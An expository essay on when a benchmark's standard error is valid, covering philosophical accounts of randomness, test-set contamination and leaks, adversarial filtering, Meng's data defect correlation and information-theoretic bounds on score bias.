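In *Levi, Petersen, and Direct Inference*, Kyburg (1983) replies with a dilemma. If someone draws Petersen at random from among Swedes, 90% of whom are Protestant, the chance that Petersen is Protestant seems to be 0.9. But applying this principle in every case leads to trivial results, with probabilities that could lie almost anywhere between 0 and 1. If the principle works only in some cases, there has to be a way to tell which. In *The Reference Class*, Kyburg (1983) concedes that his earlier system made it hard to be sure of having found the right class, and offers a simpler definition of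 randomness to guide the choice.

Levi also objected that Kyburg's system violates confirmational conditionalization, a rule for how probabilities should change as someone learns more. The Swedish example shows how this can happen. Suppose Petersen lives in Malmö, where the share of Protestants is 85%, 91% or 95%, but nobody knows which. The figure for all Swedes, 90%, lies between the lowest and highest of these, so Kyburg's rule gives a probability of 0.90 that Petersen is Protestant. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities of the three shares.

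- If one learns that the share isn't 95%, the remaining values still lie on either side of 90%, so Kyburg's answer remains 0.90. By ordinary conditioning, $(0.85a + 0.91b)/(a+b)$ must equal 0.90, which requires $b = 5a$.
- If one learns instead that the share isn't 91%, the answer also remains 0.90. Then $(0.85a + 0.95c)/(a+c)$ must equal 0.90, which requires $c = a$.

With weights in the ratio 1:5:1, the average over all three values is $6.35/7$, or about 0.907, but Kyburg's rule gives 0.90. No choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfies all three requirements.

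This is fatal only if probabilities based on evidence must obey that rule. Stone argues in *Kyburg, Levi, and Petersen* that Levi's charge doesn't settle the dispute, and that Kyburg hasn't shown that Levi's criteria for choosing a reference class are faulty. On Stone's reading, the example reveals defects in other parts of both systems.

For benchmarks, Kyburg's rule and Levi's principle differ in practice when an evaluator knows something worrying but has no statistics about it. Suppose the developer hired one of the people who wrote the items, and nobody knows how often that leads to a leak. Under Kyburg's rule, the evaluator would keep the ordinary 95%, because total ignorance about the narrower class never overrides a known figure. This seems harder to accept than ignoring a room number, because a leak would almost certainly raise the score. Levi's principle would avoid this mistake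 but might leave the evaluator unable to give any error estimate.

### Exchangeability

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti treated probability as a person's degree of belief, without needing objective chances. Instead of assuming independent draws with an unknown chance, he used a judgement he called exchangeability. A sequence of scores is exchangeable for someone if the probability they give it depends only on the number of right answers, not on their order.

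De Finetti proved that if this judgement extends to an unlimited number of items, the person's beliefs must have a particular form. The probability of any sequence with $S$ right answers in $n$ items is

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \int_0^1 p^S(1-p)^{n-S}\,dF(p)$$

This is the calculation someone would make if they thought every item had the same unknown pass rate $p$, with the distribution $F$ describing their beliefs about $p$. The familiar formula therefore follows from a judgement of symmetry and doesn't require the items to be drawn at random.

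The judgement of exchangeability has to include the items that the score is meant to predict. Consider an evaluator who regards the 400 test items and all future items as exchangeable, and who starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely. The contaminated model gets 360 right. The evaluator should then give a probability of $361/402$, or about 90%, that the model will get the next item right, but its true pass rate on fresh items is 50%. The evaluator's beliefs are consistent, but the symmetry they assume between test items and future items doesn't exist. Someone who knew about the contamination would separate the seen items from the fresh ones and treat items as exchangeable only within each group.

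### Randomness in the selection mechanism

In Neyman's design-based tradition, the draw follows a design, which gives a probability to every possible list. In simple random sampling of $n$ items from $N$, each list $s$ has the same probability:

$$p(s) = \binom{N}{n}^{-1}$$

The standard error describes how much the pass rate would vary across all the lists of items that the design could have produced, if the model's score on each item stayed fixed. The formula follows from how the design selects items, so the evaluator doesn't need to believe that the items resemble one another.

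From 1926, R. A. Fisher made a related argument that agricultural experiments should assign treatments to plots at random, so that better soil, for example, wouldn't systematically favour one fertilizer. Levi (1983), in *Direct Inference and Randomization*, recounts that Fisher's friend William Gosset, who wrote as "Student", disputed this, and that randomization became orthodox after Gosset's death but continued to have critics.

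After drawing the list, the evaluator can see whether it is unrepresentative. Suppose the pool is half algebra and half geometry, and a random draw of 400 contains 215 algebra questions. About 6% of draws are at least this uneven. If the model gets 80% of algebra questions and 20% of geometry questions right, its expected score on this mix is about 52%, although its pass rate on the pool is 50%. Under random sampling, errors still average out across all possible draws, but the evaluator knows that this draw has too much algebra and should correct for it by giving the two subjects equal weight. Levi's demand for the most specific known description is practical here because the evaluator has the figures needed to apply it.

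### Four test cases

The accounts differ more clearly when applied to particular draws. In each case below, an evaluator tests a model on 400 items from a pool of 1,000.

If the evaluator publishes the drawing program and its random seed while the developer is still training the model, anyone can run the program and get the list of test items. A developer who picks 100 items can now make sure that all 100 are in the test. The seed is part of $z$ in the extended definition of pseudorandomness, so the draw fails that definition completely.

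The standard error is not valid if the developer learns which items were drawn before finishing the model, because the formula treats the scores as fixed and the developer can still change them. This is true even if the evaluator chose the seed by rolling dice, although a design-based statistician would be roughly right to call that draw random. Publishing the same seed after the developer has finished the model would not cause this problem.

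Under Church's definition, the program's output isn't random even if the seed stays secret, because an algorithm generates it. That seems too strict, since a developer who can't work out the seed can't use the algorithm to predict the output. De Finetti's theory doesn't fit a bystander who has the seed but hasn't run the program. A person with fully coherent beliefs must give probability 1 to anything that follows by calculation, so the theory can't represent the bystander's uncertainty about the list the program would produce. Murty and colleagues' definition can cover this case because it allows limits on what the observer can calculate.

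The evaluator numbers the items from 000 to 999 and reads the decimals of pi three at a time, skipping repeats, so the test begins with items 141, 592, 653, 589 and 793. The selection involves no chance, so each item's probability of being in the test is either 0 or 1, and the design gives no standard error. The sequence also fails Church's definition of randomness, as any calculable sequence must, although Church doesn't mention pi.

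Kyburg and de Finetti could still accept the draw. The evaluator has no reason to think that the digits of pi are related to the items' difficulty, and can judge the drawn items to be like the others. This holds only while the developer doesn't know the rule, because anyone who knows it can predict the whole list, even if the list has nothing to do with difficulty.

Whether the list counts as pseudorandom depends on which tests the class $D$ includes. For any fixed list, some test accepts that list and no other, just as some function picks out the 1s in any of von Mises's sequences, so no fixed list would pass if $D$ included every test. In practice, the answer depends on whether the developer would think of trying pi, and a developer who suspected a simple rule probably would.

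**A list in a sealed envelope.** Years ago, the evaluator rolled dice to choose the items and locked the list away. The list is now fixed, so in one sense it is no longer random, but the developer has no information about it. Kyburg can therefore treat the items as random members of the pool, and de Finetti can treat them as exchangeable with the rest of it. The design-based argument also works, because the dice gave every list the same probability and nobody has adjusted the model to the chosen list since. The age of the draw doesn't matter by itself. Von Mises would not assign a probability to this particular list, but he could describe a long series of such draws.

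**A leaked list.** The evaluator follows the same procedure, but someone copies the list and gives it to the developer, who trains on all 400 items. The evaluator has good reason to believe that the list is still secret.

The sample is still a random member of the class of samples relative to what the evaluator knows, but not relative to what the developer knows. Kyburg can accept both statements without contradiction, and de Finetti would not fault the evaluator's judgement of exchangeability. A design-based statistician would agree that the random selection was fair, but would add that the scores depend on the list of test items, so the standard error no longer follows from the design.

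### Evidence and coverage

People might call an interval valid because the evaluator's evidence supports the stated confidence, or because it has coverage, meaning that intervals produced in the same way contain the true pass rate as often as the stated confidence implies. In the case of the leaked list, the evaluator's evidence supports 95% confidence. But if the model gets about 90% on each leaked test and 50% on fresh items, almost none of the intervals from repeated evaluations under the same conditions will contain the true rate.

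Conversely, if an evaluator has strong but mistaken evidence of a leak, that evidence doesn't support 95% confidence in the interval, even though 95% of intervals from such draws would contain the true rate.

Coverage depends on which evaluations count as repetitions, so the reference class problem returns. Suppose one in ten lists that evaluators believe to be secret has leaked, and that a leak always raises the score as much as in the example. Coverage is then close to zero for the leaked lists and 95% for the others, so about $0.9 \times 95\%$, or 85.5%, of all the intervals contain the true rate. An evaluator who knows the overall leak rate but can't tell which lists have leaked should claim 85.5% confidence. If that rate is accurate, the evaluator's confidence matches the coverage for the whole class, although neither figure identifies the bad intervals.

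Whether the draw counts as random in each case depends on the account:

| Case | Random to the developer? | Can the evaluator reasonably treat the items as random? | Does the standard error follow from the design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public seed, known during training | No | No, since the developer can calculate the list | No |
| Digits of pi, rule not announced | Yes, unless the developer guesses the rule | Yes | No, because there was no chance |
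| Sealed list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaked list, believed secret | No | Yes | No, because the scores depend on the list |

The sealed list passes in every column, and the public seed fails in all of them. The other two cases are disputed. For the digits of pi, the dispute is over whether a sample must be drawn by actual chance, or whether it is enough that the selection rule has no relevant connection to the items. Chance has a practical advantage because the evaluator doesn't have to know every possible connection between the rule and the items.

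In the case of the leaked list, the dispute is over whose knowledge matters. Kyburg and de Finetti can explain why it was reasonable for the evaluator to report the interval, but a reader who wants to know how often such intervals are right needs to consider what the developer knew. If the evaluator later discovers the leak, the evidence no longer supports the interval, but the interval's coverage was just as poor before the discovery.

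## When the standard error holds

Accounts of randomness disagree about whether the leaked list is random, but the validity of the standard error depends on the narrower question of whether an item's presence in the test affects the model's score on it.

### The independence condition

The independence condition requires that the model and its test settings, such as the prompt and available tools, do not depend on which items the evaluator draws. If this condition holds and the draw is random, the pass rate on the test is an unbiased estimate of the pass rate on the whole pool, and it has the usual standard error.

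To prove this, fix the model and let $s_i$ be its score on item $i$ in a pool of $N$ items. The pool's pass rate is $\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum s_i$. Let $R_i$ be 1 if item $i$ is among the $n$ items in the test and 0 if it isn't, so that the test's pass rate is $\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum R_i s_i$. In a random draw that is independent of the model, every item has the same chance, $n/N$, of being in the test. Therefore

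$$\mathbb{E}[\bar{s}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}[R_i]\,s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{n}{N}\,s_i = \mu$$

Every pair of items also has the same chance of appearing together, $\frac{n(n-1)}{N(N-1)}$. The earlier variance calculation for a finite pool relied only on these equal chances, so the standard error is again the simple one multiplied by the finite-population correction. If the model's answers vary between runs, $s_i$ is its average score on item $i$, and this variation adds to the variance as before.

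This is the design-based approach described earlier. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) presents it for surveys in general, and *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the accuracy of image classifiers.

The proof relies on independence when it takes $s_i$ outside the expectation. If the developer adjusts the model after learning the draw, $s_i$ can depend on $R_i$, and this step fails. Let $\delta_i$ be the model's expected score on item $i$ when the item is in the test, minus its expected score when it isn't. The bias is then

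$$\mathbb{E}[\bar{s}-\mu] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Cov}(R_i, s_i) = \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\bar{\delta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average of $\delta_i$ over the pool. If presence in the test raises an item's expected score by 10 points on average, and the test covers a small part of the pool, the pass rate will be almost 10 points too high.

For any fixed model, about 95% of possible draws of test items give a 95% interval that contains the model's pass rate on the whole pool. This guarantee may not hold if the developer has seen the draw, because they can then build a model for which that draw is one of the other 5%.

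A holdout set is data that researchers keep out of training and use to estimate a model's accuracy. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that the estimate and its confidence interval are valid because the model is independent of the holdout set. But researchers usually use a holdout set more than once. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that when a practitioner uses one model's holdout result to choose the next model, later models depend on the holdout set. The possible error in their accuracy estimates depends on how much those results reveal about the set.

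### Knowledge of the items that does no harm

A developer who knows nothing about which items are drawn can't adapt the model to that selection. The condition is therefore met as long as the model can't find the answers during the test and the evaluator doesn't use the model's results to choose the items.

Ignorance isn't necessary, however. A developer may download the list of test items and never use it. The model may also have solved an item reliably before the developer trained on it, leaving no room for improvement. In both cases $\delta_i$ is zero, and if training on the test items doesn't affect the model's score on any item, the proof goes through as before. (If training helps on some test items and hurts equally on others, the bias is zero but the standard error may be wrong.)

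A model may also forget items that it saw early in training. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that 12 repetitions of an entire benchmark eventually had no effect on the model's score. Even examples that the model had seen 144 times could lose their effect after enough further training, which here meant five times the amount of text that the Chinchilla rule, a common guideline, recommends for a model of that size.

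*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with the same questions and a different model. After the same amount of further training, the effects of 144 repetitions and of the smallest number of repetitions were still statistically significant, but the effects of the numbers in between were not. This odd pattern suggests that chance affected some of these results. Forgetting therefore seems real but not always complete, and a developer who trains on test items shortly before release gives the model little time to forget them.

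*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments that deliberately added benchmark items to training data, and concludes that models memorize and use these items. A record that the developer trained on test items is therefore good reason to suspect bias, but it doesn't establish how large the bias is.

### Training before and after the draw

The timing of the draw can matter more than the number of items the developer used. Suppose the pool has 10,000 items, the test has 400, and a model gets 50% of unseen items and 95% of memorized items right.

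In case A, the developer trains on 3,000 items from the pool, and the model memorizes them. The evaluator then draws 400 items at random. On average, 120 of these are among the 3,000. In case B, the evaluator draws first. The developer gets hold of 120 of the 400 test items and trains only on those. The expected score is the same in both cases:

$$\frac{120 \times 0.95 + 280 \times 0.50}{400} = 0.635$$

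The formula then gives $\sqrt{0.635 \times 0.365/400}$, or 2.4 points, in both cases. The pass rate on the pool differs, because the model in case A has memorized 30% of the pool and the model in case B has memorized only 1.2%.

| | Case A: trained on 3,000 pool items, then the draw | Case B: the draw, then trained on 120 test items |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Published standard error | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |
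| 95% interval at the expected score | 58.8% to 68.2% | 58.8% to 68.2% |
| Pass rate on the pool | 63.5% | 50.5% |
| Pass rate on unseen items | 50% | 50% |

In case A, the standard error of 2.4 points is correct for the pool. The number of memorized items in the test varies from draw to draw, typically by about 9 above or below 120, and the formula already accounts for this variation. The condition holds because the developer knew nothing about the draw, despite knowing a great deal about the pool.

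In case B, the score is 13 points above the pool's pass rate, or more than five standard errors. Being in the test raised the chance that the model had memorized an item from zero to 30%, and memorizing an item raised its expected score by 45 points, so $\bar{\delta}$ is 13.5 points. Multiplying by $1 - 400/10{,}000$ gives about 13. The published error still roughly describes how much scores would vary if someone repeated the whole process with a new draw, a new leak and new training each time. The scores would typically fall about 2.2 points from their average, but that average would be 63.5%.

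Neither interval is a reliable guide to how the model does on new tasks, because both miss 50%. The interval in case A misses even though the evaluator drew the test properly, because the model is independent of the draw from the pool but not of how the pool was selected.

The two published results look identical. To distinguish them, a reader needs to know when the evaluator drew the test, when the developer finished the model, and whether the developer had access to the pool.

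### Partial prediction

A developer may be able to predict some of the draw without knowing the full list. Suppose the developer trains on $m$ items from the pool and $k$ of them turn out to be in the test. If memorizing an item raises its expected score by $g$, the error for the pool is on average

$$g\left(\frac{k}{n} - \frac{m}{N}\right)$$

Chance overlap between the training items and the test does not raise the expected score above the pool's pass rate. In case A, the developer trained on 3,000 of the pool's 10,000 items, and the expected overlap is 120 of the 400 test items. Both shares are 30%, so the error averages zero. If the developer had guessed well enough for 180 of its 3,000 items to be in the test, it would have trained on 45% of the test and 30% of the pool. The expected score would then be 70.3%, which is 6.8 points above the pool's pass rate of 63.5%.

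This calculation requires knowing which items the developer used. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived a more general expression for the error, originally to judge surveys in which people choose whether to respond. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that for any sample, random or not,

$$\bar{s}-\mu = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $f = n/N$ is the share of the pool in the test, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores in the pool, and $\rho$ is the correlation across the pool between whether an item is in the test and whether the model gets it right. Meng calls $\rho$ the data defect correlation.

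The derivation takes one line. Pick an item uniformly at random from the pool and let $R$ and $s$ be its values. The test's pass rate is $\mathbb{E}[Rs]/\mathbb{E}[R]$ and the pool's is $\mathbb{E}[s]$, so

$$\bar{s}-\mu = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,s)}{\mathbb{E}[R]} = \frac{\rho\,\sqrt{f(1-f)}\;\sigma}{f}$$

which simplifies to Meng's expression. This is plain algebra, so it holds for a single test without any assumption about how the items got there.

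Under simple random sampling, the average of $\rho^2$ is exactly $1/(N-1)$, so in a pool of 10,000 the correlation is typically about 0.01 in either direction. It would be about 0.029 for the developer who guessed 180 items and about 0.053 in case B. The correlation in case B moves the score by 13 points, although most people would call a correlation of that size negligible.

In a larger pool, an even smaller correlation can do comparable damage. Take a test of 500 items from a pool of a million, with a correlation of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The share $f$ is 0.0005, and the error is

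$$0.005 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.9995}{0.0005}} \times 0.5 \approx 0.112$$

or about 11 points. The published standard error would be 2.2 points. Meng measures the loss with an effective sample size, which is the size of the random sample that would have an equally large typical error:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

In this example, the 500 items are about as informative as 20 items drawn at random. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a large survey before the 2016 US election. At that correlation, responses from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

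A correlation of 0.005 is larger than it looks, though. With a pool pass rate of 50%, this test would contain about 306 of the 500,000 items the model gets right and 194 of the 500,000 it gets wrong, so an item the model can solve is nearly 60% more likely to be in the test. The correlation is tiny because the test leaves out about 99.95% of each group. Even if the model could solve all 500 test items, the correlation would be only 0.022.

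Meng concludes from the identity that if the correlation stays the same, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the population size. That seems right for surveys, where the correlation reflects how people decide whether to respond, but it does not carry over directly to leaks. If 120 of 400 test items leak, the score is about 13 points too high whether the pool has 10,000 items or a million, while the correlation falls from 0.053 with the smaller pool to 0.0054 with the larger. For leaks, the share of the test the developer knew is a more useful measure than the correlation.

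An evaluator can't determine $\rho$ from the test scores alone, because they contain no information about the items outside the test. In an election, the vote count eventually shows how wrong the survey was. Similarly, an evaluator who still has the rest of the pool can run the model on it, which in case B would give about 50% on the other 9,600 items.

The identity compares the model's score on the test with its score on the pool, both taken after any training. In case A, training changed the scores throughout the pool, which adds another error for anyone who wants to know how the model does on unseen items. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) deals with a similar problem in surveys, where question wording can distort the recorded answers. It calculates $\rho$ from the total error, including any such distortion, so $\rho$ still measures data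 quality but is no longer simply a correlation between responding and the true answer.

### What bias does to a 95% interval

If a score is biased by $b$ standard errors, the chance that its nominal 95% interval contains the true pass rate is

$$\Phi(1.96-b) - \Phi(-1.96-b)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Meng gives this formula with 2 in place of 1.96. The table applies it to a test of 400 items on which a model would get 50% without contamination. As before, memorizing an item raises its expected score by 45 points. The right-hand column shows how long a test would have to be for a bias of 2.5 points to reach that many standard errors.

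| Bias in standard errors | Bias in points, 400 items | Memorized items that would cause it | Actual coverage | Test length at which 2.5 points is this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 95% | n/a |
| 1 | 2.5 | 22 | 83% | 400 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 44 | 48% | 1,600 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 67 | 15% | 3,600 |

Memorizing 22 of the 400 items, less than 6% of the test, reduces coverage from 95% to 83%. At this bias of one standard error, about 17% of intervals lie entirely above the true rate and 0.15% lie entirely below it. If a developer knew 44 items, the interval would miss the true rate more than half the time.

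As with unrepresentative items, lengthening a test doesn't reduce the bias if the same share of its items has leaked. The standard error still shrinks, so readers become more confident in a biased score. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

The outcome depends on which items the evaluator adds. If the original 400 include 22 memorized items and the evaluator adds 1,200 fresh ones, the memorized items become a smaller share of the test and the bias falls to 0.6 points. The standard error falls to 1.25 points, and coverage rises to about 92%.

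Meng suggests using the errors of similar past surveys to judge how large the correlation might be in a new one. Evaluators could do the same with earlier tests for which they later obtained fresh items, if they have reason to think that developers' access to the items hasn't changed.

### Comparing models with unequal exposure

A comparison between two models can still be valid when contamination has made their individual scores useless, because the bias in the difference between two scores is the difference between their biases. If both models gain 13.5 points from contamination, the gap between them is the same as it would have been on fresh items.

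The gains may differ, however. Suppose two models both get 50% of unseen items and 95% of seen items right. One developer trained on 120 of the 400 test items and the other on 60, so the expected scores are 63.5% and 56.75%. If the models' scores on individual items have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's paired formula gives a standard error of 2.4 points for the difference. The gap of 6.75 points is 2.8 standard errors, which most readers would accept as clear evidence that the first model is better.

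The unpaired formula, which ignores the correlation between the models' scores, gives a standard error of 3.5 points, so the gap is just under 1.96 standard errors. The paired formula's extra precision therefore makes a false difference look more certain.

Equal exposure can still distort a comparison. Suppose both developers train on the same 120 items, but one model would get 90% of unseen items right and the other 50%. If memorization raises both to 95% on the leaked items, the stronger model gains 1.5 points overall and the weaker one 13.5. Their gap shrinks from 40 points to 28. The ranking stays the same, but a reader would underestimate the stronger model's lead.

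How often this matters depends on how much the gains vary between models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) separates contamination into a uniform component, which raises every model's score, and a differential component, which changes the ranking. The study calibrated its measure on 74 versions of Llama-2-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned on one benchmark under known conditions. Some were trained on the original test items, others on paraphrases, and a control group only on the benchmark's legitimate training data. When applied to 47 publicly released models, the measure showed mostly uniform contamination that rarely changed the order.

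That result is reassuring about rankings but less so about the gaps between scores, which can grow or shrink without changing the order. The calibration also sets a floor below which the measure can't detect contamination. Two models 2 points apart on a 400-item test could swap places if one had memorized 18 more items than the other.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* reports larger differences between models. Twelve models answered 100 multiple-choice questions, seeing only rewritten versions. In the control condition, one copy of the model passed on the question as faithfully as possible. In the other conditions, between one and nine copies each deleted part of the question, reworded the rest and added irrelevant material. Damaged questions shouldn't be easier than faithful ones, so the paper treats better scores on them as a sign that scattered clues had helped the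 model recall the original. With eight rewriters, 10 of the 12 models did better than in the control condition. Qwen3-Next-80B did better in all nine of the damaged conditions, and DeepSeek-Chat in only one.

The evidence for unequal contamination is weaker than these counts suggest. With nine rewriters, about a quarter of the answers changed between right and wrong, which gives a standard error of about 5 points for a single model's gain, so most of the differences between individual models could be chance. Across all 12 models, 180 answers changed from wrong to right and 116 from right to wrong, and that imbalance is harder to attribute to chance. But it may have causes other than contamination. Nine partial versions may together preserve more of a question than a single copy does, and nine rewordings may help a model that has never seen the question. The calibrated study has the stronger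 design, because its measure was checked on models whose contamination was known.

### Items that a particular model failed

An evaluator can break the independence condition even if the developer has no information about the items. Benchmark makers often want difficult items, so they run an existing model on a large pool and keep only the items it gets wrong, a practice known as adversarial filtering. The selection of items then depends on that model and biases its score downward, whereas a leak would bias it upward.

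Suppose a model's chances of solving the items in a pool are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's example, so its pass rate on the pool is 50%. The evaluator runs it once on every item and keeps the failures. If $x$ is the chance of solving an item, the model's expected pass rate when it tries the surviving items again is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-x]} = \frac{1/6}{1/2} = \frac{1}{3}$$

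Suppose a model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a pool of items, and the test keeps only the items it fails. On a second attempt, the model would get about 33% of those items right, because some of its failures were bad luck. Two other models with the same spread of chances would score higher. One that finds similar items hard, with a correlation of 0.5 between its chances and the filtering model's, would get about 42%, and one with unrelated strengths would get 50%. All three models are equally good on the full pool, but their expected scores on the filtered test span 17 points.

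For a random draw of 400 surviving items, the published standard error is about 2.4 or 2.5 points for each model. It correctly describes the error for the population of items that the filtering model failed, but not for the original pool.

Experiments support the concern about related models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered several language-understanding datasets with models of different strengths, and found that the filtered test could be unfairly hard for a model that shared its pretrained base with the filter. Stronger filters also lowered the scores of every model tested. On two datasets, SNLI and MNLI, all the models ended up between about 35% and 45%, so a few extra right answers could move a model several places in the ranking.

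Filtering also changes what the benchmark covers. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that it can remove every item testing a skill that the task requires, if the filtering model has already mastered that skill. A later model that lacks the skill would then lose no points.

Items with wrong answer keys also survive the filter, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 2% of the keys in a pool of 10,000 items are wrong and the filtering model solves 90% of the other items. It will appear to fail all 200 items with wrong keys and will actually fail 980 others, so items with wrong keys make up 17% of what remains. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) manually checked 27 items on which every generative model in its panel disagreed with the reference answer, and found some mislabelled. In one,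 the reference solution miscopied a continued fraction but still arrived at the answer for the original.

Some benchmark makers instead keep items that models have handled well. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused to answer. Since refusal is the safe response here, models from those families might score higher than they would on unfiltered questions. To check for this, the makers compared 15 models from the filtering families with three others on 2,345 questions. The check is sensible, but with only three outside models it can't easily distinguish an advantage due to filtering from a real difference in safety.

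An evaluator can use predictions about a model without biasing the score, as long as the draw still gives every item a known chance of selection. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Fogliato and colleagues use, weights each score by the inverse of that chance. Suppose an evaluator predicts which half of a 10,000-item pool a model will find hard, and the model in fact gets 20% of the hard half and 80% of the easy half right. The evaluator draws 300 hard items and 100 easy ones. The raw pass rate would be about 35%, but each hard item represents 16.7 items in the pool and each easy one represents 50, so the weighted pass rate is

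$$\frac{60 \times 16.7 + 80 \times 50}{10{,}000} \approx 0.50$$

which is the pool's pass rate.

Fogliato and colleagues found that grouping items by predicted performance before drawing them could make the estimate much more precise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, this method needed only about a tenth as many labelled images as simple random sampling to reach the same precision. On Stanford Cars it needed about a fifth as many, and on a third dataset it needed just as many. Poor predictions reduce precision but don't cause bias, because each item's weight depends only on its chance of selection.

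The same weighting can't correct for adversarial filtering, because the items that the filtering model solved had no chance of selection. To estimate the pool's pass rate, the evaluator has to sample some of the solved items too.

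## How far limited knowledge can move a score

The bias calculations so far required knowing which items the developer trained on and how much the model gained on each. Outsiders rarely know either. A cruder method needs only a single number for how much the developer knew about the draw. It gives the largest average bias that this much knowledge could cause.

The number is called mutual information. The mutual information between two things is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Learning the answer to a yes/no question provides one bit if both answers were equally likely, and learning which of 1,024 equally likely lists an evaluator drew provides ten. In symbols,

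$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\ln\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

The natural logarithm gives the information in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, every ratio in the sum is 1, so the information is zero. When $X$ is the draw and $Y$ is the finished model with its test settings, the independence condition is that the information is zero.

### The bound

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, studied analysts who look at many results and choose one to report. They proved that the average bias of the reported result has a limit, which depends on the mutual information between the results and the choice. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended the result to learning methods that can produce infinitely many different models. For scores between 0 and 1 on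 $n$ independently drawn items, it becomes

$$|\text{average bias}| \le \sqrt{\frac{I}{2n}}$$

where $I$ is the information, in nats, that the model carries about the draw. Developers can't build more information about the draw into a model than they have, so their own knowledge also sets a limit.

To derive the bound, let $b$ be the average bias and imagine shuffling the process, so that the same models and the same draws occur equally often but pair up at random. The average bias after shuffling is zero. Mutual information measures how far the real pairs differ from the shuffled ones, and a standard inequality limits how much any average can differ between the two. For every $\lambda > 0$,

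$$\lambda b \le I + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{\lambda(\bar{s}-\mu)}\right]$$

Because each score lies between 0 and 1, the last term is at most $\lambda^2/8n$. Dividing by $\lambda$ gives $b \le I/\lambda + \lambda/8n$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{8nI}$, where it equals $\sqrt{I/2n}$. The same argument works for a negative bias.

The table shows the bound for two test lengths. The last column is the bound divided by the standard error at a pass rate of 50%. That standard error is 2.2 points for 500 items and 0.5 points for 10,000.

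| Information about the draw | Largest average bias, 500 items | Largest average bias, 10,000 items | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2.6 points | 0.6 points | 1.2 |
| 10 bits | 8.3 points | 1.9 points | 3.7 |
| 100 bits | 26 points | 5.9 points | 12 |
| 361 bits | 50 points | 11 points | 22 |

With 361 bits of information, the bound on bias for a 500-item test reaches 50 points, which excludes no possible score for a model whose true pass rate is 50%. About 45 characters of plain text hold 361 bits. For the same number of bits, a longer test lowers the bound in points but not in standard errors, because the bound and the standard error both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

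Ten bits of information about the answer key can raise a test score by about 7 points. Suppose the test has 500 true/false questions, the developer's model scores no better than chance, and an insider with the answer key can send the developer ten bits. If the insider reveals ten answers, the expected score rises from 50% to 51%. But the two could instead agree in advance on 1,024 random answer sheets. The insider then marks them all and sends the number of the best one, which also takes ten bits. That sheet scores 57.3% on average, close to the bound of 58.3%.

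One bit of information about how whole answer sheets perform can therefore move a score much more than one bit about a single item. This matters because developers who see test scores are getting information about whole answer sheets.

### Knowing the pool but not the draw

Mutual information can greatly overstate how far knowing individual items can move a score. An item's exact wording or measurements may take many bits to describe, but a single item can't change a score on 500 items by more than 0.2 percentage points. With continuous data, such as a measurement with unlimited decimal places, one item can contain infinite information. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes that the bound based on mutual information then sets no limit.

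Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, avoid this by counting only knowledge of which items were drawn. They imagine $2n$ items arranged in $n$ pairs. A coin toss sends one item from each pair to the data that the algorithm sees, which here is the test, and the other becomes a "ghost" item. Conditional mutual information is the information that the finished model provides about the coin tosses to someone who already has all $2n$ items. A model that reveals $k$ of the test items and nothing about the others has $k$ bits, however long the items are, and the maximum is $n$ bits. The bound on average bias is

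$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{CMI}}{n}}$$

with CMI again in nats. For the same number of nats, this is twice as large as the earlier bound.

For 22 revealed items on a 400-item test, the bound is 28 points, though memorizing 22 items in the earlier example raised the score by only 2.5 points. Steinke and Zakynthinou give a tighter bound for models that make almost no mistakes on the test. If a model that reveals 22 items always gets all 400 right, its average error rate on the whole population is at most 11.4%.

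This way of counting suits a developer who has seen the pool but not the draw. In the earlier example, the developer trained on 3,000 pool items before the draw, so the model contained a lot of information about the wording of some test items. Given the pool, however, the model contained no information about which items the evaluator drew. The conditional information is therefore zero, which agrees with the earlier finding that the score was unbiased for the pool.

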